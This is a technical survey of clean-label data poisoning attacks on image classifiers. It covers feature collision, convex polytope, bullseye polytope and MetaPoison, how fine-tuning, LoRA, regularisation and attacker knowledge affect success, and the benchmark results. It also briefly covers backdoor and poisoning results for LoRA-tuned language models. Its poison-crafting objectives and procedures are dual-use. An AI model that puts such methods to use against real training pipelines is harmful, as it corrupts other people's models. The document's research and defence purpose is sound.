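$$\min_{\{c^{(i)}\},\,\{x_j\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|f^{(i)}(x_t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c^{(i)}_j f^{(i)}(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|f^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

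while keeping every pixel of each poison $x_j$ within ε of its base image. The weights again have to be non-negative and add up to one. Dividing by the squared length of the target's features stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. Each substitute has its own weights, so the target may sit in a different part of the polytope in each network.

In each round of the search, the attacker first holds the images fixed and finds the best weights for each substitute. The attacker then keeps those weights fixed, moves the pixels one step in the direction that reduces the objective, and clips any pixel change that exceeds ε. During the search the substitutes run with *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of neurons each time, so that a few networks behave like a larger and more varied collection.

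Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10. They pretrained the networks on 4,800 images of each class and fine-tuned them on 500 other images, 50 per class. The attacker used five altered ship images to try to make the network classify a particular frog image as a ship, and the experiment covered 50 different frog images. The attacker had 18 substitute networks with six architectures, trained on the same images as the victims' extractors but not identical to any of them. When the extractor was frozen during fine-tuning, feature collision against all 18 substitutes succeeded at most half the time on each of the eight victim architectures. Convex polytope's success rate was close to or above 50% on most of them.

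Schwarzschild and colleagues object that this comparison was uneven, because convex polytope strictly limited the change to each pixel, while feature collision only penalized the total change. The original paper gives ε = 0.1 for all its experiments, so it is unclear whether they are right. That limit is also generous, since it lets each pixel change by 25.5 on a 0 to 255 scale, about three times what the CIFAR-10 benchmark permits.

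### Fixing the weights in advance

Aghakhani and colleagues noticed two problems with convex polytope. Once the target is inside the polytope, the objective is zero and the search has no reason to move it further from the edge. The search is also slow: of roughly 17 hours on a graphics card for five poisons, about 15 went on finding the weights. Their own attack, *bullseye polytope*, solves both problems by fixing every weight at $1/k$:

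$$\min_{\{x_j\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|f^{(i)}(x_t) - \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} f^{(i)}(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|f^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

The poisons' average now has to match the target, which places the target at the centre of the polytope.

This may look like feature collision with several poisons, and Zhu and colleagues did describe feature collision as convex polytope with equal weights. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this is wrong. Feature collision adds up a separate distance for each poison, and a standard identity shows the difference. With $\bar p$ for the average of the poisons' features,

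$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|p_j - t\|^2 = k\,\|\bar p - t\|^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\|p_j - \bar p\|^2$$

The term $k\,\|\bar p - t\|^2$ is the bullseye objective, apart from scaling. The other term penalises spread among the poisons, so feature collision forces every poison onto the target. Bullseye polytope does not penalise spread, so each poison can keep more of its own features.

Aghakhani and colleagues argue that the centre is better than other points inside the polytope because a central target has further to go before it leaves the polytope in the victim's feature space. This is true in two dimensions, but five points span at most four dimensions and a feature space has hundreds, so almost any shift will take the target off the polytope, however central it was. Averaging gives a better explanation. Suppose that in the victim's network each poison misses its intended position by an independent random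 error with mean zero and expected squared length $\sigma^2$. The average of the poisons with weights $c_j$ then has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2\sum_j c_j^2$. This is $0.2\,\sigma^2$ for five equal weights, and twice as large for weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Real errors are probably correlated, which would reduce the advantage of equal weights.

The experiments are consistent with either explanation. Aghakhani and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly convex polytope spread its weights across five poisons. The average was about 1.70 bits out of a maximum of 2.32, equivalent to equal weights on only a little over three poisons. To check that the gain didn't come just from fixing the weights, they also ran nine versions of the attack with unequal fixed weights. Versions with more even weights generally succeeded more often.

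With frozen fine-tuning and the same images, substitutes and victim architectures as in the earlier experiment, bullseye polytope succeeded in 42.5% of trials after 800 rounds, compared with 37.25% for convex polytope. A variant of bullseye polytope averages the poisons' features over three random draws of dropout in every round, which steadies the search. Averaged over the whole search and all eight victims, its success rate was 7.44 percentage points higher than convex polytope's. Over 4,000 rounds, convex polytope took 1,002 minutes. The three-draw variant took 88 minutes, about 11 times as fast, and plain bullseye polytope took 47, about 21 times as fast.

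The time difference grows with the number of poisons. For ten poisons and 800 rounds, convex polytope took 603 minutes and bullseye polytope took seven. An attacker who needs one set of poisons may not mind waiting overnight, but the wait is a problem for researchers who want to test a defence against hundreds of attacks.

Neither attack depends entirely on a large ε. With a limit of 0.03, close to the benchmark's, bullseye polytope still succeeded in 33% of trials. Attackers who have the victim's exact extractor do much better. In such a white-box test with a limit of 8 levels, *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) found that bullseye polytope succeeded in 86% of 100 set-ups and feature collision in 40% of 20.

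### When the features move

This geometry assumes that the poisons and the target stay in place in feature space, but end-to-end fine-tuning moves them. Shafahi and colleagues showed this with a small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which had a test accuracy of 74.5% on CIFAR-10. They made one poison from an image of a frog to collide with an image of an airplane, added it to the CIFAR-10 training set, and trained all the layers for ten more epochs.

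Before retraining, the features of the poison and the target overlapped. Afterwards, the poison's features were back among those of the frogs, and the target's were still among those of the airplanes. The decision boundary had turned by a fraction of a degree, compared with 23 degrees in the paper's experiment with a frozen feature extractor. The paper's explanation is that the poison exploits flaws in the early layers and that retraining repairs them. The clean label helps the victim here because the poison really is a picture of a frog, and a network that can change its features can learn to represent it as one.

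A first-order calculation makes this more precise. (It is a standard way to analyse one training step, not a result from the poisoning papers.) Take two classes and a score $s(x) = w \cdot f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the feature extractor and a positive score means the poison class. One small training step on the poison $x_p$ raises the score of any image $x$ by roughly $\eta\rho\,K(x, x_p)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $\rho$ is larger the more wrongly the network classifies the poison, and

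$$K(x, x_p) = f_\theta(x)\cdot f_\theta(x_p) + \nabla_\theta s(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta s(x_p)$$

With a frozen extractor, only the product of the features remains. After a perfect collision, this product is the same for the target as for the poison, so both scores rise together until the network classifies the poison correctly. End-to-end fine-tuning adds the product of the gradients, which depends on how the network processes each image in every layer. A frog and an airplane have different pixels and different activations in the early layers, even if their final features are the same. The product is therefore usually larger for the poison paired with itself than for the poison paired with the target. The poison's score rises faster, and once the network classifies the poison correctly, $\rho$ shrinks towards zero and the target's score stops changing.

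Shafahi and colleagues found a way around this by making the images themselves overlap. They blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before the search,

$$x_b \leftarrow \gamma\,x_t + (1-\gamma)\,x_b$$

with an opacity $\gamma$ of 30%, and made many poisons from different base images. With 50 such "watermarked" poisons, a chosen bird came out as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. The boundary still hardly moved. Instead, the retraining pulled the target into the poison class along with the poisons.

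For one airplane target, they also left out each ingredient of the attack in turn. The attack failed without the watermark, without the feature-collision search, and when all 50 poisons came from a single base image. Training on many altered copies of one image, which resembles a known defence against adversarial examples, made the network more robust.

It is doubtful whether such poisons are still clean-label. A watermark at 30% opacity can change a pixel by as much as 76 levels out of 255. Shafahi and colleagues say that the watermark is often hard to recognise, but admit that the frog images watermarked with airplanes do not always look clean.

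Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 poisons and randomly chosen classes, and it succeeded 92% of the time, more often than in the original. They trained for twice as many epochs, which may be part of the reason. But the success rate fell to 4% with a ResNet-18 as the victim, and to 7% with a limit of 8 levels per pixel. The victim also retrains on the same 50,000 images that it used for pretraining, so in effect the attacker changes the dataset only for the last few epochs.

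End-to-end fine-tuning can also be attacked. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) dropped feature collision and optimised the poisons directly for their effect on training. The method simulates two training steps on the poisoned data, measures how the target's classification has changed, and works backwards through both steps to find which pixels to alter. It repeats this for 24 networks at different stages of training, so that the poisons don't depend on one set of weights.

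In a close copy of the 2018 experiment, Huang and colleagues reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images. Their attack worked without a watermark and changed each pixel by at most 8 levels. In a plot of the features from a successful attack with five poisons, the poisons were far from the target, but retraining still moved the target across the boundary. The attack required a similar amount of computation to the earlier one, with 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison compared with 12,000, not counting the training of the 24 networks. Retraining therefore defeated the 2018 attack by changing features that the attacker had assumed were fixed, and an attacker who plans for this can do much better.

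### Matching the target in every layer

Convex polytope met the same obstacle. Against victims fine-tuned end to end, poisons that surrounded the target only in the last layer's features succeeded less than 5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore asked the poisons to surround the target at several depths. They divided each substitute into $n$ blocks and wrote $f^{(i)}_{1:l}$ for the output of the first $l$ blocks of network $i$. The objective then becomes

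$$\min\ \sum_{l=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|f^{(i)}_{1:l}(x_t) - \sum_{j} c^{(i)}_{l,j}\,f^{(i)}_{1:l}(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|f^{(i)}_{1:l}(x_t)\|^2}$$

with separate weights for every block and the same limit on the pixels. Their reasoning was that a classifier built on the early blocks alone would generalise worse than the whole network and so be easier to mislead. Cutting a network at several depths also gives the attacker a greater variety of substitutes.

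Calculating the effect of a single training step suggests a further reason. For a fully connected layer, the dot product of the poison's and the target's gradients has the dot product of their inputs to that layer as a factor. Training on poisons whose activations resemble the target's in every layer therefore changes the network's output for the target more. The watermark probably works in the same way, by making the poison resemble the target from the pixels onward.

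The victim models in this experiment had all their layers retrained on 500 images, five of them poisoned. The attacker had twelve substitute models with four architectures. The multi-layer attack succeeded more than 60% of the time against victims with each of these four architectures.

Equal weights helped more when the extractor was fine-tuned than when it was frozen. Aghakhani and colleagues applied the bullseye objective to several layers in the same way and stopped every attack after 1,500 rounds. Averaged over eight victims, plain bullseye polytope did 18.25 percentage points better than convex polytope, and the three-draw variant did 26.75 points better. Their runs took 15 and 98 minutes respectively, compared with 1,180 minutes for convex polytope. Part of the lead may come from stopping early, since Zhu and colleagues had allowed convex polytope up to 4,000 rounds, but running that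 many would take an attacker more than two days.

Neither attack worked on GoogLeNet, one of the four victims whose architecture was not among the substitutes. Both teams attributed this to its design, which differs from the substitutes' designs more than those of the other victims do. This is plausible because all the other networks in the experiment have shortcut connections that carry the output of one layer past the next, and GoogLeNet doesn't. But GoogLeNet is only one architecture, and Aghakhani and colleagues used the code and most of the settings of the earlier experiment, so the failure of their attack is not fully independent evidence. The result also shows that an average over eight victims can hide one on which the attack fails completely.

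### Good generalisation can help either side

The convex polytope attack seemed to work better against networks that generalise well when the feature extractor was frozen, but worse against them when it was fine-tuned. With frozen extractors trained on different images from the substitute networks, the attack worked better on large networks such as DPN92 and DenseNet121 than on smaller ones such as SENet18 and MobileNetV2. Zhu and colleagues saw the opposite with end-to-end fine-tuning and poisons made for the last layer only. The attack never succeeded on ResNet50, although the substitutes included that architecture, and it succeeded most often on the smaller ResNet18, which was not among the substitutes.

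The difference makes sense given which part of the network has to distinguish the poisons from the target. When the extractor is frozen, only the linear head can do this, using only the fixed features. A good extractor probably represents new images similarly to its training images, so a polytope of poisons built around the target in other good extractors' feature spaces is more likely to enclose the target in this one's too. When the extractor is trainable, whatever makes it good at distinguishing ships from frogs also helps it learn that the poisons are ships and the target is not.

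The rerun by Schwarzschild and colleagues fits this account. Their poisons misled an AlexNet variant with 74% test accuracy 92% of the time, while ResNet-18 models trained without data augmentation reached 87% accuracy and mostly resisted. But the evidence is thin, because Zhu and colleagues used one pair of classes and a handful of architectures that differ in much more than generalisation. They also suggest another explanation for the frozen case, which is that larger networks overfit more to their training set. A proper test would train one architecture to several levels of accuracy and attack each version.

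### LoRA, adapters and prompts

Many practitioners now use LoRA or another method between the two extremes. *Adapters* are small trainable modules inserted between the frozen layers, and *visual prompt tuning* trains either a few extra inputs to a frozen network or a pattern added to every image. All of these methods can change an image's features, though they train far fewer parameters than end-to-end fine-tuning does.

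As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of a targeted clean-label attack without a trigger, either on a vision transformer or on an image classifier adapted in any of these ways. The closest experiments each differ in at least one important respect.

Three of the papers concern backdoors in prompt tuning. In *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023), the attacker poisons the images used to train a prompt, which is close to the threat model here, but the attack also needs a trigger in the test image. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024) presents another trigger attack, on prompts for vision transformers. In *BadBone* (2026), the attacker tampers with the pretrained network itself, so users who train prompts on it inherit the backdoor.

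*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) includes a LoRA experiment that also starts from a tampered network and uses a trigger. The victim adapted a ResNet-18 from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, by training 2.54% of the parameters. The backdoor worked 54.98% of the time. This result shows that a hidden flaw in the pretrained weights can survive LoRA, but it does not establish that a few poisoned fine-tuning images could create one.

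How far LoRA moves the features matters more for clean-label poisoning, and there is some indirect evidence on this. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested adversarial examples made on three public vision models against fine-tuned versions of the same models. The examples still worked after LoRA but were much less effective after full fine-tuning. This suggests that LoRA preserves much of the original feature space, including the geometry that an attacker computes from the public weights.

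There is similar but tentative evidence from language models. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of targeted poisoning, found a mean attack success rate of 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, although the models were about equally useful. The suggested reason is that LoRA confines the update to a small space, where the poison has relatively more influence. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) also found that backdoor attacks on language models fine-tuned with LoRA succeeded in 85% to 89% of cases when 2% of the training data was poisoned.

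If image classifiers behave the same way, LoRA should be easier to poison than end-to-end fine-tuning and harder to poison than a frozen extractor. But the number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to how much harder. In the ResNet-18 experiment, 2.54% of the parameters was 291,554 weights, or more than a hundred per image in a fine-tuning set of 2,500. That is probably more than enough to move five poisons back to their own class.

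## Whether the victim overfits: the role of training settings

The convex-hull guarantee holds only if the trained head gives the poisons their assigned labels. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* argues that real heads do, because a "rational victim" keeps training until the network fits the whole training set, including the poisons. The victim trains this long because accuracy on new images often keeps improving after the training loss has levelled off.

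Zhu and colleagues take the observation about accuracy from a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues. Work by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues suggests a reason, which is that gradient descent keeps widening the margin long after the training error reaches zero. But neither result shows that fitting every image improves accuracy when someone fine-tunes on a few hundred of them.

### What "overfitting" means here

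In this literature, "overfitting" can mean three different things: that a network reaches zero training error, giving every training image its assigned label; that it fits the poisons in particular; or that it generalises badly, doing much worse on new images than on its training images.

The attacker needs the network to fit the poisons. Zero training error guarantees this, but the error can be close to zero even if the network fits none of them, because they make up so little of the training set. With 5 poisons among 500 images, or 25 among 2,500, a head that gets every clean image right and every poison wrong has a training accuracy of 99%. With one poison among 1,801 images, its accuracy is 99.94%.

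The attack can work on a model that generalises well. The heads that separated dogs from fish fitted every training image, including the poison, and still classified more than 99% of test images correctly. Bad generalisation also doesn't guarantee that the attack will work, because an undertrained head can do badly on new images without having fitted the poisons.

A victim can also fit the poison without misclassifying the target. With a single poison, fitting it guarantees the attack's success only if the feature extractor is frozen and maps the poison and the target to exactly the same features. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained AlexNet end to end with one poison, the network fitted the poison but still classified the target correctly.

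### Victims built to overfit

Zhu and colleagues chose the victim's settings so that it would overfit the 500 fine-tuning images; they did not measure how often victims overfit. They trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. They used a learning rate of 0.1, which they describe as large, for training a head alone, and 0.0001 for end-to-end fine-tuning. Other experiments used quite different settings.

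| Experiment | Layers trained | Training images | Optimiser and learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, dogs and fish | head | 1,801 | Adam, 0.01 | 100 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | all | about 50,000 | Adam, 0.0000185 | 10 |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, repeat of the CIFAR-10 attack | all | about 50,000 | Adam, 0.0000156 | 20 |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, frozen extractor | head | 500 | Adam, 0.1 | 60 |
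| Aghakhani and colleagues, end to end | all | 500 | Adam, 0.0001 | 60 |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, CIFAR-10 benchmark | head | 2,500 | SGD, 0.01, then 0.001 | 40 |

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Aghakhani and colleagues compared the test accuracy of these victims with that of victims trained more gently, so they did not show that the victims' training settings were rational. Overfitting may not have helped in the 500-image experiments. The extractor had already trained on 4,800 images of each of the same ten classes, so a head probably needs little training to classify new images well.

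The amount of training may affect whether poisoning succeeds, judging by the two end-to-end attacks on AlexNet with 50 watermarked poisons. Shafahi and colleagues caused randomly chosen airplanes to be classified as frogs 53% of the time. Schwarzschild and colleagues succeeded 80% of the time with the same pair of classes. They used a slightly lower learning rate but trained for twice as many epochs, giving the poisons more opportunity to change the network. However, the two studies used separately trained networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training time.

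### Ordinary training often fits closely enough

An attacker may not need the victim to use extreme training settings. In the dog-and-fish experiment, most of the rotation of the decision boundary came in the first of 100 epochs. Shafahi and colleagues took this to suggest that the attack might work even if the victim trained badly. This evidence is fairly weak, because a head that starts from random weights does most of its learning in the first epoch anyway, and a rotated boundary does not by itself show that the target has changed class.

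The victims in the CIFAR-10 benchmark are more realistic. They train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same learning rate to every weight, and with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned such networks on 2,500 unpoisoned images and recorded average training accuracies of 99.98% for ResNet-18, 99.97% for MobileNetV2 and 99.93% for VGG11, so each network made fewer than two errors on average. Networks trained with ordinary settings can therefore fit a small fine-tuning set almost completely.

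This doesn't show that the same settings would fit 25 poisons. A head can easily fit most clean images because they lie among others of their class, but a good poison lies among images of another class.

Close fitting is also not enough for every attack to succeed. When the attacker had the victim's exact extractor, feature collision succeeded in 22% of the benchmark's trials and convex polytope in 33%. (One appendix table in the paper gives 16% and 24%, but the main table and the results page that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues maintain agree on the higher figures.) Bullseye polytope succeeded in 85% of trials against victims with the same training settings. Poisoning can therefore work under these settings, and the low success rates of the other two attacks must come largely from where they place their poisons.

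### Poisons that the head does not fit

In the experiments of Aghakhani and colleagues, the victim models fitted only 84% of the poisons, although their training settings came from an experiment meant to produce overfitting. The models probably had enough capacity to fit them all. Even the ResNet-18 victim has 512 features, more than the 500 training images, so some head fits every image unless some feature vectors are weighted sums of others. Sixty epochs of training apparently did not produce such a head.

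Aghakhani and colleagues blamed most failures on clean images of the target's true class that lay close to the target. The ridge model shows how these images compete with the poisons. Suppose that $k$ poisons with the label +1 and $m$ clean images with the label −1 all have exactly the target's features. If $s$ and $a$ describe the head trained without either group, the target's new score is

$$s' = \frac{s + (k-m)\,a}{1 + (k+m)\,a}$$

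Each clean image at the target's position cancels one poison. If $a$ is very large, the score approaches $(k-m)/(k+m)$, and the target gets the larger group's label. No linear head can fit both groups when their features are identical, because it gives them the same score. When the clean images are close to the poisons but not identical, a head with enough features can fit both groups, but it may need very large weights and a long training run.

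The results with different numbers of poisons are consistent with this. When Aghakhani and colleagues increased the number of poisons from three to ten, the share of them that the head fitted rose from 82% to 89%, and the attack succeeded more often. The poisons' average did not generally get closer to the target, so a better position cannot explain the improvement. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that larger groups of poisons more often outnumber the clean images near the target.

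Unfitted poisons can't fully explain the failures, however. The attack with five poisons succeeded in 42.5% of trials. The heads fitted 84% of the poisons overall, so even if they fitted every poison in the successful trials, they must have fitted at least 73% in the failed ones. In many failures, the head fitted most of the poisons and still classified the target correctly.

An experiment with weaker perturbations shows why a high fitting rate can even be a bad sign for the attacker. Raising ε from 0.01 (about 2.5 levels out of 255) to 0.03 lowered the share of poisons the heads fitted from 96% to 82%, but raised the attack's success rate from 4.5% to 33%. This is probably because a barely altered picture of a ship still has the features of a ship, so the head can fit it easily without moving the boundary near the frog. An effective poison needs features that are unusual for its label, which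 also makes the head more likely to misclassify it.

### Settings used in pretraining

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether the success of earlier attacks depended on unusual training choices. They first reproduced each attack in roughly its original setting. They then pretrained the networks again with data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images, and with normalisation, which rescales each colour channel to a standard range. They did this once with Adam and once with SGD. Each success rate comes from 100 trials, with a standard error of about 3 to 5 percentage points.

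| Pretraining | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly as in the original experiments | 92% | 88% |
| Normalisation, augmentation and Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Normalisation, augmentation and SGD | 51% | 12% |

In both the published paper and its preprint, the main text gives a success rate of 19.09% for convex polytope with SGD, while the appendix table gives 12%. A rate of 19.09% is impossible with 100 trials but matches 21 successes in 110. It is probably left over from an earlier run, so the table is more reliable.

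The main text also attributes much of the drop to SGD, but the tables only partly support this. With normalisation and augmentation in place, replacing Adam with SGD raised the success rate of feature collision from 42% to 51%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only convex polytope did worse with SGD, and even that comparison is uncertain because the appendix lists SGD as the optimiser for every ResNet-18. If the list is complete, the 88% baseline already used an SGD-trained extractor. That baseline also used normalisation, so augmentation would then be the only change behind the fall to 12%.

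Augmentation and normalisation raised the AlexNet's test accuracy from 74% to 82% with Adam and to 86% with SGD. The higher accuracy may partly explain the feature collision results, since all of this victim's layers were fine-tuned and more accurate networks seem to resist that kind of attack better.

All these changes were to pretraining, so the experiment does not show that a practitioner who fine-tunes with SGD or augmentation is safer. In the convex polytope baseline, the victim trained its head with Adam at a learning rate of 0.1, a setting Zhu and colleagues chose to produce overfitting. If the victim kept that setting when only the pretraining changed, as the paper's description implies, then 88% of attacks failed even with fine-tuning meant to overfit.

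The low figure for convex polytope also depends on the data. In this experiment, the fine-tuning images came from the pretraining dataset. The same attack succeeded in all 100 trials against extractors pretrained on CIFAR-100, also with SGD and augmentation. Augmented pretraining is therefore not a reliable protection, and a practitioner who downloads a public network can't control how it was pretrained.

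### What a penalty on large weights does

Regularisation, whose strength in the ridge model is $\lambda$, discourages a head from fitting unusual images. An attacker who adds $k$ poisons with the label +1 flips the target when $s + ka$ is positive, where $s$ is the target's clean score and $a$ is the influence of one poison. A larger $\lambda$ reduces $a$, which raises the number of poisons needed, but it also shrinks $s$ towards zero, which lowers that number by bringing the target closer to the boundary.

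If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two effects cancel exactly. With unit variance, $X^\top X$ is $n$ times the identity matrix, and a target whose unregularised score is −1 now has

$$s = -\frac{n}{n+\lambda}, \qquad a = \frac{d}{n+\lambda}$$

The attacker still needs more than $n/d$ poisons for any value of $\lambda$, because the penalty makes every score smaller without changing which side of the boundary the target is on.

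Regularisation helps when the variances are unequal, as they are in real feature spaces. Write $v_i$ for the variance along direction $i$. For a typical target,

$$a \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{v_i}{v_i + \lambda/n}$$

A direction counts almost fully if its variance is much larger than $\lambda/n$ and hardly at all if its variance is much smaller. The penalty therefore removes low-variance directions, which help the poison stand out from the clean data, before it has much effect on high-variance ones. If the high-variance directions contain most of the information about the classes, the penalty weakens the poison more than it weakens the clean head.

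In a hypothetical example, there are 2,500 training images, each with 512 features. Fifty directions in feature space have variance 1 and contain all the information about the classes, and the other 462 have variance 0.01. Each poison has exactly the same features as the target.

| λ | Influence of one poison, a | Target's clean score, s | Poisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.205 | −1.00 | 5 |
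| 100 | 0.056 | −0.96 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | −0.71 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | −0.20 | 45 |

A moderate penalty more than triples the number of poisons needed for the attack and only slightly lowers the clean score. Stronger penalties bring diminishing returns, and in this example the number never exceeds 50, or 2% of the training set. The penalty would lower the clean score more if the low-variance directions contained useful details, such as small lesions in a chest X-ray.

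In neural-network training, this penalty usually takes the form of *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The benchmark's networks use a weight decay of 0.0002. With 2,500 images and a squared loss, this corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.5, and the attacker in the example would still need only five poisons. The conversion is rough for a classifier, because the logistic loss flattens as the network fits an image, and the penalty then matters relatively more. Still, it suggests that a routine weight decay setting gives little protection.

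### Stopping early and augmenting during fine-tuning

Stopping early has a similar effect to regularisation. Suppose the victim trains the ridge model's head by gradient descent from zero weights, without a penalty, on half the average squared error. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the head has learned a fraction

$$1 - (1 - \eta v_i)^T$$

of its final weight along direction $i$. With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps are enough to learn almost all of a direction with variance 1, but only about 10% of a direction with variance 0.01. Learning 95% of the latter takes about 3,000 steps. In the example above, the low-variance directions supply 90% of a single poison's influence when there is no penalty. A victim who stops once the main differences between the classes are in place would therefore cut off much of that influence.

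Adam may weaken this protection. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients can move about as fast as weights with large ones, and the head can learn low-variance features sooner. This may partly explain why the boundary in the dog-and-fish experiment rotated so quickly, but Shafahi and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with another optimiser.

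Random crops and flips during fine-tuning are not enough to stop a well-made attack when the attacker has the feature extractor. The benchmark augments the poisoned images in this way, and bullseye polytope still succeeded in 85% of trials. Augmentation may weaken a poison, because the attacker computes it for one exact arrangement of pixels. A random crop or flip changes that arrangement each time the victim uses the image, and the altered copy may no longer have the features the attacker intended.

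None of the experiments in this section varied early stopping, weight decay and augmentation separately during fine-tuning. A useful test would hold the extractor and the poisons fixed, change one setting at a time, and report the share of poisons the head fits, the attack success rate, and the accuracy on clean test images for each setting. That would show whether a victim can avoid fitting the poisons without losing accuracy, and so whether the rational victim has to overfit.

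### When poisons change the choice of penalty

So far, $\lambda$ has been fixed in advance. In practice, a victim often trains with several values and keeps the one that performs best on a separate validation set. The poisons change the trained weights for every value of $\lambda$, so they can also change which value the victim selects.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, included this choice in the attacker's problem. In simplified notation, the victim and the attacker pursue two goals at once:

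$$\min_{\lambda}\ L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{D_p}\ G(D_{\text{target}}, w^*)$$

$$\text{where}\quad w^* = \arg\min_w\ L(D_{\text{train}} \cup D_p,\ \lambda,\ w)$$

The victim chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the loss $L$ on the validation images $D_{\text{val}}$. The attacker chooses the poisons $D_p$ to maximise $G$, a measure of the damage to a set of target images. Both $L$ and $G$ depend on $w^*$, the weights from training on the clean and poisoned data together. Earlier studies held $\lambda$ constant while the attacker added more poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this makes learning algorithms look more fragile than they are.

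The experiments tested logistic regression and deep networks on CIFAR-10 and two datasets of simpler images, handwritten digits and clothing, using both L2 and L1 penalties on the weights. When the victim selected the penalty strength $\lambda$ on a small set of trusted images, the selected value rose with the number of poisons, and the stronger penalty reduced the damage. A value fixed in advance could leave the model easy to poison if it was too low, or reduce accuracy even without an attack if it was too high. In deep networks, the poisons could affect the later layers more, and giving each layer its own penalty could help.

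The experiments, however, concern a different kind of attack, in which the attacker tries to raise the overall error, knows everything about the victim, and can choose both the features and the labels of the poisons. Such an attack makes the model visibly worse on the validation images, and the victim selects a stronger penalty because it improves the validation result.

A targeted clean-label attack has much less effect on the validation accuracy used to choose $\lambda$. In the dog-and-fish experiment, a successful poison lowered test accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average, or about two images out of 1,099. A change that small would usually not show up on a validation set of a hundred images, so the victim would choose nearly the same $\lambda$ as without the poison. For real protection, the victim would probably have to set a stronger penalty than the one that performs best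 in validation, and accept some loss of accuracy on clean images.

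## What the attacker is assumed to know

A victim can fit every poison and still classify the target correctly if the poisons lie in the wrong part of its feature space. Where they lie depends on what the attacker knew when making them. The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe only what the attacker knows about the feature extractor, but the published attacks also differ in what they assume about the data and the target. Five kinds of knowledge matter:

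- the weights of the victim's feature extractor
- its architecture
- the images used to pretrain it
- the other images in the fine-tuning set
- the exact target image

| Attack | Weights | Architecture | Pretraining images | Rest of the fine-tuning set | Target image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (Koh and Liang) | known | known | not needed | known | exact |
| Feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) | known | known | not needed | unknown | exact |
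| Convex polytope (Zhu and colleagues) | unknown | known for some victims | the same or similar | unknown | exact |
| Bullseye polytope (Aghakhani and colleagues) | unknown | known for some victims | the same in most tests | unknown | exact |
| Bullseye polytope with several views | unknown | known for some victims | the same | unknown | other photographs of the same object |

An attacker who has the weights of the victim's extractor also has its architecture, and has no use for the pretraining images. Without the weights, the attacker has to train substitute models, and training them on the extractor's pretraining images helps.

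People who make adversarial examples can query the victim's classifier many times and train a substitute to copy its answers. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* assumes that the attacker never sees the victim's outputs. If the victim fine-tunes only once, the attacker has no outputs to see, because the poisons must be ready before the classifier exists. But Zhu and colleagues point out that poisons made without access to a particular victim may work on several victims.

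The attacker usually needs to know only one thing about the rest of the fine-tuning set, which is that it includes the poison class. Seeing the set would still help the attacker choose a target with no clean neighbours, which caused most of the bullseye polytope attack's failures.

### The same test for every attack

Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark measures how much knowing the extractor's weights helps the attacker. The attacker receives a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100. The victim freezes an extractor and trains a new head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of which are poisons made with an ε of 8. The benchmark tests every attack on the same 100 randomly chosen combinations of target, poison class and base images.

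In the white-box test, the victim uses the attacker's own ResNet-18. In the black-box test, the same poisons are added to the training sets of two victims with different architectures, VGG11 and MobileNetV2, and the benchmark reports the average result across the two. All three feature extractors were pretrained on CIFAR-100.

A second version uses TinyImageNet. The attacker has a VGG16 pretrained on 100 of its classes and may place 250 poisons. The victim trains a head on the other 100 classes. The black-box victims are a ResNet-34 and a MobileNetV2.

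Aghakhani and colleagues added a grey-box test on CIFAR-10, in which they tried the benchmark's published poisons on another ResNet-18 with different weights. The table gives success rates in percent. The two backdoor attacks, included for comparison, also put a 5-by-5-pixel patch on the target.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, same extractor | CIFAR-10, another ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, other architectures | TinyImageNet, same extractor | TinyImageNet, other architectures |
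|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 6 | 7 | 49 | 2 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 10 | 8.5 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 6 | 9.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

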